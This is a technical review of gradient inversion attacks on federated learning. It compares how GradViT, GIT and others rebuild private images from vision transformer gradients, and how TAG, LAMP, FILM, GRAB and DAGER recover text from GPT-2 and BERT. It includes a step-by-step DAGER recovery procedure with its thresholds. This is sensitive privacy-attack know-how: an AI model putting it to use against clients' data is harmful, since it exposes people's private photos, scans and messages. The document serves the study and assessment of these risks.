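The main test used ImageNet photographs at 224 by 224 pixels in batches of eight. The table compares GradViT with GradInversion, including a version of GradInversion that uses the network's stored averages instead of the private batch's exact statistics.

| Attack | Model attacked | PSNR (higher is closer) | LPIPS (lower is closer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradInversion, exact batch statistics | ResNet-50 | 12.9 | 0.484 |
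| GradInversion, stored averages | ResNet-50 | 11.2 | 0.633 |
| GradInversion | ViT-B/16 | 10.8 | 0.708 |
| GradViT | ResNet-50 | 11.6 | 0.454 |
| GradViT | DeiT-B/16 | 13.3 | 0.413 |
| GradViT | ViT-B/16 | 15.5 | 0.295 |

GradViT on ViT-B/16 outperforms all earlier methods on both measures. The published pictures show the right objects against roughly the right backgrounds, but they aren't exact copies. A PSNR of 15.5 corresponds to a mean squared error of about 0.028, so a typical pixel is off by about a sixth of the full brightness range. The scores seem to come from a single batch of eight images, and the paper gives no error ranges.

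Hatamizadeh and colleagues added the terms one at a time to see what each contributed. Gradient matching with the seed penalty and the standard smoothness penalties achieved a PSNR of 11.4 and an LPIPS of 0.498. Adding the image prior from the first step made both slightly worse, at 11.3 and 0.504. Delaying the prior improved them to 13.4 and 0.412, and adding the patch-edge loss improved them to the final 15.5 and 0.295, so each of these two changes raised PSNR by about two decibels. They tried only this order, so it's unclear how well the patch-edge loss would work without the image prior.

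The gradient mismatch also fell at each stage, from 8.1 for random noise to 4.2 with basic matching, 3.0 with the delayed prior and 2.3 with the patch-edge loss. The last drop is surprising because an extra penalty gives the search another constraint to satisfy, which normally makes the gradient fit worse. The most likely explanation is that the search had been stuck on badly arranged patches that fit worse. This counts against the idea that all arrangements fit equally well. The true batch would have a mismatch of zero, so even the best reconstruction was still some distance from an exact solution.

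Larger batches produced worse reconstructions. Hatamizadeh and colleagues tested batches of up to 30 ImageNet images, the most their GPU memory allowed, and the main visual features were still recognisable at that batch size.

### Picking a face out of 15,000

GradInversion recovered eyes, mouths and noses from ResNet-50 gradients but put them in the wrong places. Yin and colleagues suspected that classifying ImageNet images doesn't require a model to learn much about how a face fits together, and that a model trained for face recognition might behave differently.

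Hatamizadeh and colleagues tried to recover 112-by-112 photographs of celebrities from the gradients of such a model, a modified vision transformer called Face-Transformer. At batch size 4, the reconstructions closely resembled the originals, including the hair, clothing and some of the background. This fits Yin and colleagues' guess, although the attack and the architecture had also changed.

GradViT tested whether reconstructions could be identified by checking if each one's nearest neighbour, among photographs of 15,000 different people, was the original. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet measured the similarity. All four reconstructions matched at batch size 4, and six of eight matched at batch size 8. Cleaning up the batch of eight with a face generator raised its matches to seven. Random guessing would succeed about 0.007% of the time. The match rates fell further for larger batches.

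These percentages are less precise than they look, because the experiment ran only once for each batch size and the difference between 75% and 87.5% is one face. The attacker in this test also searches a collection that contains the original photograph, which is easier than matching against other photographs of the same people. But a face recogniser might do better than the general ImageNet network used here, so the test could either overestimate or underestimate the risk.

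Yin and colleagues tested GradInversion on 240 ImageNet photographs at batch size 48. About 28% of the reconstructions were closer to their own original than to any other image in the dataset. This identification rate nearly doubled when they chose the image with the largest gradient in each class, so an average over random images can understate the danger to unusual ones.

### What the attacker needs

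GradViT needs every layer's gradient, computed on one batch from one client at weights the attacker knows. A server running FedSGD without secure aggregation has all of this, but a server running FedAvg doesn't.

GradViT also requires a lot of computation. The researchers used an NVIDIA DGX-1, a server with eight GPUs, and ran 120,000 steps, compared with 20,000 for GradInversion. Each step differentiates through a gradient computation, which takes more computation than an ordinary training step. Hatamizadeh and colleagues acknowledge that this may hinder attacks at scale. It is less of an obstacle for someone who particularly wants a single hospital's data, since the attacker can store an update and work on it later.

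### Which gradients leaked most

Hatamizadeh and colleagues repeated the attack on ViT-B/16 with parts of the gradient missing. Without the gradients from layers 1 to 4, PSNR fell from 15.5 to 14.0. Without those from layers 5 to 8 it fell to 11.1, and without those from layers 9 to 12 it fell to 10.3, which is barely better than noise. They conclude that deeper layers carry more information about the images.

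That conclusion is too strong, because the experiment measures only how useful each layer is to GradViT's search. When layers 9 to 12 were missing, the attacker still had the first attention layer's gradient, which contains the span of the patch vectors, as the algebra of linear layers shows. A client that withheld only the deep layers would hinder GradViT but remain vulnerable to attacks that start from the first layer.

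In a second experiment, GradViT used gradients from only one kind of layer at a time. Attention gradients alone gave a PSNR of 13.6 and an LPIPS of 0.408. Gradients from the MLP layers, the small networks that process each position separately, gave 12.3 and 0.568. Attention alone was still about two decibels short of the full attack, and the MLP gradients also leaked a good deal, although the paper sums up the result as "attention is all that reveals".

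Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *How Does a Deep Learning Model Architecture Impact Its Privacy?*, ran a similar test on ViT-B with a simpler attack and no learned prior. Attention gradients again gave better reconstructions than MLP gradients, at 39.6 decibels against 37.0, even though the attention layers have half as many weights. These scores are much higher probably because the images were tiny; the size of the model's head suggests they came from the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset. The patch and position embeddings, which come before any attention layer and make up less than 1% of the model, leaked the most. Their gradients alone scored 67.4, compared with 43.7 for all the gradients together.

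### Do vision transformers leak more than convolutional networks?

Hatamizadeh and colleagues say vision transformers are significantly more vulnerable to gradient inversion than convolutional networks, and they attribute this to attention. Their main comparison is between GradViT on ViT-B/16 and GradInversion on ResNet-50, so both the attack and the architecture differ.

GradViT's run on ResNet-50 partly separates the effect of the method from that of the architecture. It scored worse than GradInversion on PSNR (11.6 against 12.9) and only slightly better on LPIPS (0.454 against 0.484). This is partly because GradInversion had the private batch's exact statistics. GradViT did better on both measures than the version of GradInversion that used stored averages. So GradViT isn't bad on a convolutional network, but it still recovers considerably more from ViT-B/16 than from ResNet-50.

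But the two models also differ in size and training. ViT-B/16 has more than three times as many weights as ResNet-50, though ViT-S/16, which is close to ResNet-50 in size, still scored 13.7 and 0.412. Training seems to matter about as much as architecture. DeiT-B/16 has the same design as ViT-B/16 but was trained differently, and it scored 2.3 decibels lower. That gap is wider than the 1.6 decibels between DeiT-B/16 and ResNet-50. Yin and colleagues saw a smaller effect with GradInversion, whose PSNR fell from 12.9 to 11.8 when they changed how ResNet-50 was trained. The patch-edge loss also targets a problem that convolutional networks don't have, so GradViT may suit transformers better.

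Zhang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by choosing models of similar size, training them with the same recipe, and attacking them all with the gradient-matching method of Geiping and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, reconstructions from ResNet-50 had a PSNR of 11.3, while those from Swin-T, a transformer that computes attention within small windows of the image, had a PSNR of 36.2. For the larger pair, ResNet-101 and Swin-S, the scores were 11.6 and 37.9. At these scores, the ResNet reconstructions are unrecognisable, while the Swin reconstructions are near-perfect copies. On ImageNet, the transformers' reconstructions also looked clearly better.

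They then attacked ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network with many of the design choices of transformers but no attention. It scored 31.9, much closer to Swin-T than to ResNet-50. To find out why, they converted ResNet-50 into ConvNeXt-T in steps and repeated the attack after each one. Cutting the image into patches at the first layer raised PSNR from 10.6 to 13.0. Removing most of the activation functions (the nonlinear operations between layers, such as ReLU) raised it from 12.4 to 29.9, by far the largest jump. Replacing batch normalisation with layer normalisation raised it from 30.6 to 36.9, slightly above Swin-T.

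A convolutional network without attention leaked just as much, so attention can't be necessary for this kind of leak. Zhang and colleagues still list it among the causes, based on their test of ViT-B's separate parts, and they say that a theoretical explanation is missing. Their results support the broader claim that transformers leak more than ResNets under the same attack, at least on small images, but much of the difference comes from design choices that newer convolutional networks share.

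## Do image attacks work on vision transformers as they are normally trained?

GradViT recovered recognisable ImageNet photographs from ViT-B/16 gradients, but it relied on a second network that had already learned what such photographs look like. Valadi and colleagues (revised 2026) tested attacks without a learned prior on five standard ImageNet models and recovered recognisable structure from only one.

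### Gradient matching without a learned prior

The test conditions favoured the attacker. An honest-but-curious server received the gradient of one image after one training step and knew the image's label. The researchers also turned off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and makes its gradients harder to reproduce. The models were in their usual ImageNet form, with 224 by 224 pixel images.

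The attack followed Geiping and colleagues in matching the gradient's direction and penalising differences between neighbouring pixels. It could also push the reconstructed image's average activations towards values measured on other images, and the attacker kept whichever of those images worked best. Valadi and colleagues drew five photographs at random and targeted the one that was easiest to recover from Swin-T. They then attacked each model 30 times on that photograph while an automated search tuned the attack's settings.

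| Model | Design | SSIM | What was visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | Attention within small windows | 0.387 | Coarse structure and colours |
| ConvNeXt-T | Convolutional, no attention | 0.343 | Faint overall colour |
| SwinV2-T | Revised version of Swin | 0.338 | Faint overall colour |
| MaxViT-T | Convolution and attention combined | 0.214 | Almost entirely noise |
| ViT-B/16 | Standard vision transformer | 0.017 | Almost entirely noise |

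SSIM separates these outcomes poorly because matching the overall colours of an image also raises the score. Swin-T scored just 0.044 higher than ConvNeXt-T, but only the Swin-T picture had recognisable structure. Valadi and colleagues therefore judged success partly by eye.

Adding a second image to the batch defeated the attack on Swin-T. SSIM fell to 0.108, and the reconstruction was nearly all noise. Clients normally train on much larger batches.

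It's not clear why Swin-T leaks more than its successor, SwinV2-T. The two are about the same size, but SwinV2-T normalises after each block's main operation instead of before it. A similar change to ResNet-18, moving the normalisation and activation from before each convolution to after it, stopped the attack. But SwinV2-T also computes attention differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of normalisation.

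Image size also affects whether the attack works. When Valadi and colleagues adapted the first layers of both Swin models to the 32-by-32 images of CIFAR-10, the attack recovered the image accurately from both. Success on small images is therefore poor evidence that an attack will work on full-size ones, which is a problem for much of the earlier work on transformers.

ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T resisted the attack even on small images. Zhang and colleagues, however, recovered small images very accurately from ViT-B and ConvNeXt-T with a similar attack. The two groups may have adapted or trained the models differently. Valadi and colleagues also used only one target per setting, and acknowledge that choosing the ImageNet target on Swin-T may have favoured that model's weaknesses. Recovering even one easy photograph shows that a model leaks, but a failed attack on a single image is weak evidence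 that the model is secure.

### Too little information, or a poor search?

An attack may fail because the gradient doesn't contain enough information to identify the image, or because the search can't find the image even though the information is there. In the second case, a better search could still recover the image.

Valadi and colleagues tried to tell these apart by starting the attack from a corrupted copy of the private image. They mixed the true image x* with random noise x₀:

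$$x(\alpha) = (1 - \alpha)\,x_0 + \alpha\,x^*$$

At α = 1 the attack starts from the original image, and at α = 0 it starts from pure noise. The full attack ran from several points in between, on the CIFAR-10 versions of the five models. If the only difficulty is that noise is a bad starting point, the search should recover the image when it starts nearby.

The attack recovered the image accurately from the two Swin models, however noisy the starting image was. Its results on ViT-B/16, MaxViT-T and ConvNeXt-T got steadily worse as the starting image got noisier. MaxViT-T's LPIPS distance, for example, rose from 0.014 to 0.131. The final images were cleaner than the starting ones, but the researchers attribute much of this to the smoothness penalty, which removes noise from any image.

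They also tested whether reducing the gradient mismatch leads towards the true image. At points along the same path, they compared a step towards the true image with ten random steps of equal length. For MaxViT-T, at least one random step reduced the mismatch more than the step towards the true image in 76% of comparisons, so the mismatch gives little guidance to a search that starts from noise. This happened in only 9% of comparisons for ViT-B/16 and 1% for ConvNeXt-T, similar to the 5% and 0% for the Swin models that leaked.

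So on ViT-B/16 the mismatch usually points in the right direction, but the attack still fails. Valadi and colleagues think this is because many different images produce nearly the same gradient. Badiya and colleagues observed something like this directly when attacks from different starting points ended on different images with nearly identical gradients. In their experiments, though, clients sent only the gradients of small added matrices, which contain less information than a full gradient.

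The evidence that ViT-B/16's full gradient lacks the necessary information is weaker. A search that moves slowly through a nearly flat region would also finish near where it started, even if only one image minimized the gradient mismatch. The mismatch of the failed reconstructions could distinguish these explanations. If a wrong image matches the gradient as closely as the true one, the information is missing, whereas a clearly larger mismatch would mean the search stopped too early.

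The search may also be at fault. For a single image, ViT-B/16 has 197 token vectors (196 patches and one classification token) in 768 dimensions, so the first attention layer's gradient should reveal their span, which rules out nearly every other image. GradViT's search also seems to have been stuck until the patch-edge loss was added. Valadi and colleagues say their tests support but don't establish the explanation that the gradient lacks the needed information. Elsewhere they make the more careful claim that the gradient doesn't expose the image in a form that gradient matching can extract.

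Their step-by-step test is also uninformative for full-size images, because at 224 by 224 pixels the random steps were too weak to beat the step towards the target on any model, including the resistant ones.

### How much of the picture comes from the prior?

These failures don't contradict GradViT. Without its image prior and patch-edge loss, GradViT scored 11.4 decibels on ViT-B/16, not far above noise. Both groups therefore found that gradient matching with simple smoothness penalties recovers very little from this model. Valadi and colleagues say their conclusions don't extend to GradViT. In their abstract, however, they omit this qualification and call optimisation-based reconstruction "improbable" on modern models, which is too broad a claim.

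They exclude learned priors because a server may not know what its clients' data look like. That reason is much less convincing for everyday photographs than for medical scans, since anyone can download a network trained on ImageNet. Their attack also had no equivalent of GradViT's patch-edge loss, which needs no outside data. Nobody in this dispute has reported how well gradient matching works on ViT-B/16 when only the patch-edge loss is added.

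Most of the detail in a convincing reconstruction could come from the prior. GradViT uses a batch-normalisation penalty that was originally developed to synthesise images from a trained network without any data, so the penalty can make a picture look more realistic without making it more accurate.

GradViT's score fell almost to that of noise without the gradients of the last four layers. If the prior alone had been supplying the private content, the score would have stayed high. The match with the private photographs seems to have come from the gradient, with the prior helping the search to find it, though some of the fine detail may still be invented.

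Guo and colleagues ran a more direct check on a different attack, GGL, which searches the inputs of a pre-trained image generator for a picture whose gradient matches the real one. When they replaced the real gradient with random noise, GGL still produced plausible images with the right kind of content, as long as it had the label. The resemblance therefore came from the label and the generator. When the private images came from CIFAR-100, which looks quite different from the generator's ImageNet training data, the output didn't even show similar content. This experiment used ResNet-18, so it doesn't measure how much GradViT depends on its prior, but the same check would work on GradViT and would help settle that question.

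### Has anyone reproduced GradViT?

Independent evidence is limited. Ye and colleagues found no public code for the attack, so they rebuilt it from the published descriptions of GradViT and GradInversion. On ViT-S with ImageNet photographs, they got a PSNR of 14.25, an SSIM of 0.336 and an LPIPS of 0.616. GradViT's original scores on a model of that size were a PSNR of 13.7 and an LPIPS of 0.412. The rebuilt attack was about as accurate pixel by pixel (PSNR), but its images were perceptually much further from the photographs (LPIPS).

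Ye and colleagues say their version of the attack isn't optimal, and they were using it to test a defence. They also credit the attack to APRIL in one place and to GradViT in another, which leaves some doubt about exactly what they ran. Badiya and colleagues also used GradViT as a baseline and got 15.0 decibels, but on tiny CIFAR-10 images and with clients that trained only a small adapter. Neither experiment repeats the main result on ViT-B/16.

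### What the comparisons of attack types found

Guo and colleagues compared three families of attack on 64 images from each of four datasets. They ran nearly all their experiments on ResNet-18. The only transformers they tested were ones that clients fine-tuned with LoRA, so their ranking of the families applies only indirectly to vision transformers trained in the usual way.

**Optimisation-based attacks**, which include plain gradient matching, need the fewest assumptions. They worked less well with larger batches, larger images, deeper networks and better-trained models. Repeated labels also made them less accurate, because images of the same class produce similar gradients. In a batch of four CIFAR-10 images, PSNR fell from 22.0 decibels when all the labels differed to 14.0 when all four were the same. Under FedAvg, even an attacker who knew the client's exact training settings reached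 a PSNR of at most about 15 decibels on CIFAR-100.

The paper also offers a theorem to explain the effect of batch and image size. It gives a bound on the reconstruction error that grows with the square root of the total number of pixel values in the batch. The proof assumes that the attack's objective is shaped like a single smooth bowl, which is unrealistic for deep networks. The bound also applies to the total distance over all pixels, which would grow at the same rate even if the error per pixel stayed constant. The experiments are therefore better evidence that larger batches and images are harder to recover.

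**Generator-based attacks**, such as GGL, use a network that produces images. CI-Net adjusts the generator's weights and can recover actual pixels, but it worked only when the attacked model used the sigmoid activation function. It failed with several others, including GELU, which most vision transformers use. A third method trains a network to turn gradients into images, which requires a dataset similar to the client's.

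**Analytic attacks** calculate the image directly. Guo and colleagues apply the term only to attacks in which a malicious server tampers with the model. In Robbing the Fed, the server inserts a layer whose neurons respond to brightness, each with a different cutoff. Subtracting the gradients of two neighbouring neurons leaves only the contribution of images whose brightness falls between their cutoffs. If there is just one such image, dividing the remaining weight gradient by the remaining bias gradient gives an exact copy. With 1,000 neurons, the attack recovered 61 images from a single batch of 64 ImageNet photographs. The inserted layer comes before the rest of the network, so using a transformer should offer little protection. However, a client that inspects the model can spot the added layer.

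This classification doesn't account for APRIL's closed-form attack on transformers, which is analytic but doesn't require the server to tamper with anything if the model already has the right structure. In the test by Ye and colleagues, it reached an average SSIM of 0.52 on ViT-S, higher than any score in the table above, though that result is still unexplained and needs repeating. Valadi and colleagues also leave out analytic attacks, on the grounds that they usually require a malicious server, so their negative findings don't cover APRIL's attack.

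According to Valadi and colleagues, two other systematic reviews, the *SoK* review of gradient leakage and one by Carletti and colleagues, both conclude that realistic conditions constrain these attacks much more than the early demonstrations suggested. Carletti and colleagues also observe that recent attacks still match gradients much as Zhu and colleagues did in 2019, and differ mainly in what the attacker can do or know.

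### Training a network to invert gradients

The third generator-based approach has improved since those comparisons. Chen and Liu (2025), in *Gradient Inversion Transcript* (GIT), build an attacking network whose structure mirrors the model under attack. GIT first estimates the model's output, then works backwards to the image, using a small network at each stage to estimate that stage's input from its gradients and the previous estimate. The attacker trains all the small networks together on images whose gradients are known.

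The default was 10,000 such image–gradient pairs. In Chen and Liu's scenario, the attacker gets them by feeding images into one compromised client and observing the gradients it shares, which is more than an honest-but-curious attacker does. A server has the weights, so it could instead compute gradients on public images itself, but those images would still need to resemble the private ones.

Chen and Liu tested GIT on ImageNet with their own small transformer, which has four attention blocks, compared with twelve in ViT-B/16. The table includes a version that starts gradient matching from GIT's output.

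| Attack on the small transformer | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching alone | 7.6 | 0.121 | 0.943 |
| GIT alone | 15.3 | 0.377 | 0.837 |
| GIT, then gradient matching | 17.2 | 0.503 | 0.673 |

The failure of plain gradient matching fits the results of Valadi and colleagues. GIT's PSNR is close to GradViT's 15.5 on ViT-B/16, but its LPIPS is far worse than GradViT's 0.295. This comparison is rough because the models and test images differ, but it suggests that GIT gets the colours right and loses the detail. GIT is trained for low average pixel error, which a blurred picture can achieve. Chen and Liu report that GIT recovers images with large areas of uniform colour better than complex scenes.

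They also tested what happens when the attacker's data don't match the client's. They trained GIT on a general collection of faces to attack a vision transformer. PSNR fell from 17.9 dB on other faces from the same collection to 15.5 dB on a separate set of photographs of Japanese women, though the attack still worked to some extent. On a small convolutional network, cutting the training set from 10,000 pairs to 1,000 nearly tripled the squared error.

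An advantage of GIT is speed. Training took under two hours for the small transformer, and each reconstruction then took a few thousandths of a second. Adding gradient matching made the reconstructions more accurate, but each one took about 50 minutes.

### Where recovery has and hasn't been shown

| Conditions | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Small images, Swin models, no learned prior | Accurate recovery | Zhang and colleagues; Valadi and colleagues |
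| Small images, ViT-B and ConvNeXt-T, no learned prior | Conflicting results | Zhang and colleagues; Valadi and colleagues |
| One full-size image, Swin-T, no learned prior | Partial structure, lost with a second image | Valadi and colleagues |
| One full-size image, ViT-B/16, no learned prior | Noise | Valadi and colleagues |
| One full-size image, ViT-S, APRIL's analytic attack | Partial recovery, not fully explained | Ye and colleagues |
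| Eight full-size images, ViT-B/16, ImageNet prior | Recognisable but inexact, not yet reproduced | Hatamizadeh and colleagues |
| Small custom transformer, 10,000 similar images for training | Colours and rough layout | Chen and Liu |

None of these experiments recovered full-size photographs from a standard vision transformer after several steps of local training, as FedAvg clients perform, and none tested a GradViT-style prior on a transformer trained on medical scans. Valadi and colleagues warn against applying their reassuring results to medical imaging in general, because hospitals often use small convolutional networks on low-resolution images, and these networks resemble the models that leaked.

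## Can private text be recovered word for word?

An attacker can recover text word for word from the gradients of GPT-2 and similar decoders if the gradients are precise and the batch has fewer tokens than the model's hidden dimension. *DAGER* demonstrated this in 2024 with a search built on the span check. Earlier attacks, which mostly used gradient matching, tended to recover many of the right words but in the wrong order. Exact recovery is harder from encoders such as BERT, although their gradients still leak many words.

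### Why gradient matching struggles with text

Gradient matching improves a guess in small steps. This suits images, because a pixel that is slightly off still looks almost right. *TAG* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2021) explained why text is harder to recover this way. An attacker has to pick each token from tens of thousands of candidates, far more than the possible values of a pixel. One wrong token can also make a sentence meaningless. And the sensitive part of a message may be a single name or date, so recovering only the words around it achieves little.

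The search adjusts embeddings and converts them to words only at the end, so a nearly correct embedding can become the wrong word. If the original word is "Thursday" but the search ends slightly closer to "Tuesday", the attacker reads the wrong day in a sentence that still makes sense.

Word order is also hard to recover. Feng, Chegne and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training*, argue that token embeddings dominate the position vectors. Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues (2022), in *LAMP*, give the example of "weather is nice" and "nice weather is", which may match the observed gradient about equally well. Even when the right order fits better, a gradual search may not find it, because swapping two words requires passing through meaningless blends of both, which may fit worse than the wrong order does. The scrambled patches in vision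 transformers were a similar problem.

Gupta and colleagues ran the TAG attack on emails from the energy company Enron, one sentence at a time. In the best result from 20 batches, the original sentence was "We should not transfer any funds from tenaska iv to ena." and the attack returned "We should transfer any funds not from tenaska iv to iv en happens". It recovered nearly all the words, but it moved "not" and lost the recipient.

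### Attacks before DAGER

**TAG** kept gradient matching but changed how it measures distance. Deng and colleagues noticed that most entries of a pretrained model's gradient are close to zero, while a few are large. Euclidean distance responds mainly to the large ones. TAG therefore adds the absolute differences, which give small entries more influence:

$$D = \sum_l \left( \left\| G'_l - G_l \right\|_2 + \alpha_l \left\| G'_l - G_l \right\|_1 \right)$$

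Here G_l is the observed gradient of layer l and G′_l is the gradient of the attacker's guess. The weight α_l is larger for layers closer to the input. On one sentence from CoLA, a collection of short example sentences from linguistics publications, TAG recovered eight of nine tokens. Its averages were much lower. On the standard-sized BERT it recovered about 41% of tokens, and ROUGE-2, which counts adjacent word pairs, was only 7.8 out of 100. (All the ROUGE scores below are out of 100.)

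**LAMP** added a prior in the form of a language model. Balunović and colleagues alternated between two kinds of search. For a while they adjusted the embeddings by gradient matching, with a penalty to stop the embeddings from growing too long. Then they tried rearranging the sentence by swapping two tokens, moving one token, or moving a whole stretch of text. They accepted a rearrangement x′ of the current guess x only if it lowered a combined score:

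$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}(x') + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{lm}}(x') < \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}(x) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{lm}}(x)$$

The term 𝓛_rec is the gradient mismatch plus the length penalty. The term 𝓛_lm measures how improbable the text is according to GPT-2, averaged over its tokens, and α sets the weight of this term. "Nice weather is" scores worse than "weather is nice" on 𝓛_lm even if the gradient barely distinguishes them.

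On single CoLA sentences with BERT, LAMP raised ROUGE-2 from TAG's 10.2 to 51.9. Most of the improvement came from combining the rearrangements with the language model. ROUGE-2 was 29.6 without rearrangements and 26.6 when only the gradient guided them. LAMP's output was more readable than TAG's but still flawed. For example, it reconstructed "i also believe that resident evil is not it" as "i also believe that resident resident resident evil not it". The attacker in these tests knew each sentence's label and length.

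**FILM**, the attack by Gupta and colleagues, mostly avoids gradient matching. It gets the list of words in the batch from the non-zero rows of the embedding table's gradient. It then builds sentences from this list with beam search, which extends several openings one word at a time and keeps those most probable under the model being trained. Finally, it rearranges the words to make the sentence more fluent and to reduce the size of the gradient that the sentence produces.

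Gupta and colleagues report recovering a perfect word list from GPT-2 gradients. This is surprising because GPT-2 normally uses the same table for input and output, which should make the list less exact. Their version may have kept the input and output gradients separate.

In the main test, FILM recovered single sentences almost perfectly, and parts of sentences from batches of 128. But a language model can fill gaps with plausible inventions. In a batch of 16, one original sentence described a man who died in a plane crash on 29 March 1959 on the way to Bangui. FILM's version had a man dying in a plane crash on the way to "Guadalcanal, Puerto Rico, on April 6, 2015". It got the event right but the date and destination wrong, which are the kind of details an attacker would want.

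Repeating the search recovered more sentences but also produced more false ones. After 100 repetitions on batches of 16, FILM had partly recovered about a third of the sentences, where partial recovery means matching a sequence of words longer than a quarter of the original. Only 7% of its 100 outputs met that standard, and the attacker would have to work out which ones.

In **GRAB**, first presented in 2024, Feng and colleagues returned to gradient matching and made it work under more realistic conditions. Clients usually train with dropout, but earlier attacks on text had assumed it was off. GRAB estimates which parts of the network dropout disabled and adjusts this estimate together with the text. It then reorders the recovered tokens with beam search, scoring each order by its gradient mismatch, without a language model.

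In a benchmark with dropout off, GRAB recovered up to 92.9% of the text, as measured by ROUGE. With dropout on and a frozen embedding table, it scored 87.7 on ROUGE-1 (single words) and 64.3 on ROUGE-2 (adjacent word pairs) for single CoLA sentences. LAMP scored 75.9 and 36.4 under the same conditions. So the gradient seems to contain more information about word order than LAMP's random rearrangements could use.

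Even so, a high ROUGE-1 score doesn't mean exact recovery, because the metric ignores word order. GRAB reconstructed "was the child running to the car?" as "was running to the car the child?", which would get a perfect ROUGE-1. It recovered the other sentence in that batch exactly.

### How DAGER finds the tokens

DAGER is possible because the vocabulary is discrete, which hinders gradient matching but lets an attacker test every token. Testing every complete text would be hopeless, since GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of just ten tokens. DAGER instead tests single tokens first, then short openings of the text.

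It starts with the gradient of the query matrix in the first attention layer. As long as the batch has fewer tokens than the hidden dimension, this gradient's columns normally span the same space as the vectors that entered the layer. For each vocabulary token and each position, the attacker computes the vector that the model would feed into that layer. This takes very little work, since it only involves looking up the token's embedding, adding the position vector and applying any normalisation. The attacker then measures how far the vector lies from the span:

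$$\delta(z, l) = \left\| z - \text{proj}_{S_l}(z) \right\|_2$$

Here z is the candidate vector, S_l is the span of the query gradient's columns in layer l, and proj(z) is the point in that span closest to z. The distance should be zero for a token that was in the batch at that position.

To allow for rounding errors, *DAGER* accepts any token within a threshold distance of the span, set at 10⁻⁵ for the first layer. Rounding also adds faint directions to the span that don't come from any token. The attack removes these with a singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into perpendicular directions and gives the strength of each. It ignores directions weaker than a cutoff, between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ depending on the batch size.

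DAGER rejects real tokens because of rounding errors if the threshold is too strict, and accepts wrong ones if it is too loose. Rejecting a real token is usually worse, because DAGER then can't extend that sentence any further, whereas later checks can still remove a wrong token.

This token check gives the attacker a short list of tokens for each position, but it doesn't reveal which tokens belong to the same sentence. Suppose the batch contains "Anna owes Ben" and "Carl paid Dana", and each word is one token. The attacker gets the lists "Anna, Carl", "owes, paid" and "Ben, Dana". Eight sentences fit these lists, including "Anna owes Dana", which isn't in the batch.

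DAGER recovers less from some models at this stage. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each embedding before the first attention layer, so the check shows where a token was. Llama models add position information only after computing the queries and keys, so the check yields a single list of tokens for the whole batch, and DAGER has to work out all the positions in the next stage.

### How DAGER puts the tokens in order

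The same algebra applies to the second attention layer, but each vector entering that layer depends on the whole sentence up to its position, because the first layer has already mixed in the earlier tokens.

In the example, the attacker runs "Anna owes" through the first transformer block, which consists of the first attention layer and the small network after it. The block outputs a vector for "owes" that the client's model also computed, so the vector lies in the span of the second layer's gradient. The client's model never computed the vector for "Anna paid", so that vector almost certainly lies outside the span. The attacker keeps "Anna owes" and "Carl paid", drops the other two pairs, and then tests each remaining opening with "Ben" or "Dana" added.

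A decoder's causal mask hides later tokens, so the attacker can confirm that "Anna owes" is correct without knowing how the sentence ends. The complete algorithm for decoders follows.

1. Compute the spans of the query gradients in the first and second attention layers.
2. For every vocabulary token and position, compute the vector that would enter the first attention layer. Keep the token as a candidate for that position if its distance from the first layer's span is below 10⁻⁵.
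3. Begin with an empty opening, and extend it with every candidate for position one.
4. Run each extended opening through the first transformer block. Keep it if the vector at its last position is within 10⁻³ of the second layer's span.
5. Extend every surviving opening with every candidate for the next position, and repeat step 4. Stop when none of the extensions passes.
6. Remove duplicates and return the best-fitting sequences, up to the number of sentences in the batch.

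The threshold in step 4 is a hundred times looser, probably because rounding errors build up as the vectors pass through the first block.

Checking one position at a time means DAGER needs far fewer tests. Suppose a batch has eight sentences of 20 tokens, and the token check leaves exactly eight candidates at each position. There are 8²⁰ possible sentences, or about 10¹⁸. If only the correct openings survive each round, DAGER tests 8 openings at the first position and 64 at each of the other 19, for a total of 1,224. Each test uses only the first block of the model and doesn't require computing a gradient.

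*DAGER* illustrates the two checks on a batch of 32 sentences totaling 391 tokens, using the smallest GPT-2, which has a hidden dimension of 768. Over a wide range of thresholds, the token check reduced the possible starting tokens from about 50,000 to fewer than 300. The check on the second layer then left exactly the 32 correct ones.

Some wrong tokens passed the first-layer test even though the batch was well under the hidden-dimension limit, because token embeddings aren't random. At the first position, the second layer's input depends only on the starting token, so DAGER can test the same candidates there against a different set of vectors. Few wrong tokens are likely to pass both tests.

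The attacker can also use these checks to judge how far to trust the result. FILM's recovered text about a plane crash is just as fluent with the wrong date as with the right one, so fluency can't show whether the date is correct. DAGER applies a numerical test at every position, and a wrong sentence is very unlikely to pass them all when the batch is well below the limit.

### What DAGER recovered

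*DAGER* compared its attack with TAG and LAMP on 100 batches in each setting. The table shows some of the results for GPT-2, a decoder, and BERT, an encoder of similar size with the same hidden dimension. Each cell gives ROUGE-1 followed by ROUGE-2. Rotten Tomatoes sentences come from film reviews and typically have 10 to 27 words, while CoLA sentences typically have 4 to 9.

| Model and text | Batch size | TAG | LAMP | DAGER |
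|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, CoLA | 1 | 7.0 / 0.5 | 73.3 / 43.3 | 100 / 100 |
| GPT-2, CoLA | 8 | 5.3 / 0.4 | 8.9 / 1.9 | 100 / 100 |
| GPT-2, Rotten Tomatoes | 8 | 6.1 / 0.1 | 6.8 / 0.3 | 100 / 99.9 |
| BERT, CoLA | 1 | 78.9 / 10.3 | 89.6 / 51.9 | 100 / 100 |
| BERT, CoLA | 8 | 45.9 / 3.9 | 52.9 / 13.1 | 67.8 / 48.8 |
| BERT, Rotten Tomatoes | 8 | 25.4 / 0.9 | 27.3 / 2.0 | 37.1 / 11.4 |

On GPT-2, DAGER completely recovered a batch of eight CoLA sentences, with a ROUGE-1 score of 100, while LAMP and TAG recovered almost nothing, scoring 8.9 and 5.3. Even with a single sentence, LAMP turned "Sarah devoured the cakes in the kitchen last night" into "Sarah imaginary even kitchen dev devoured cakes last night", while DAGER returned the original.

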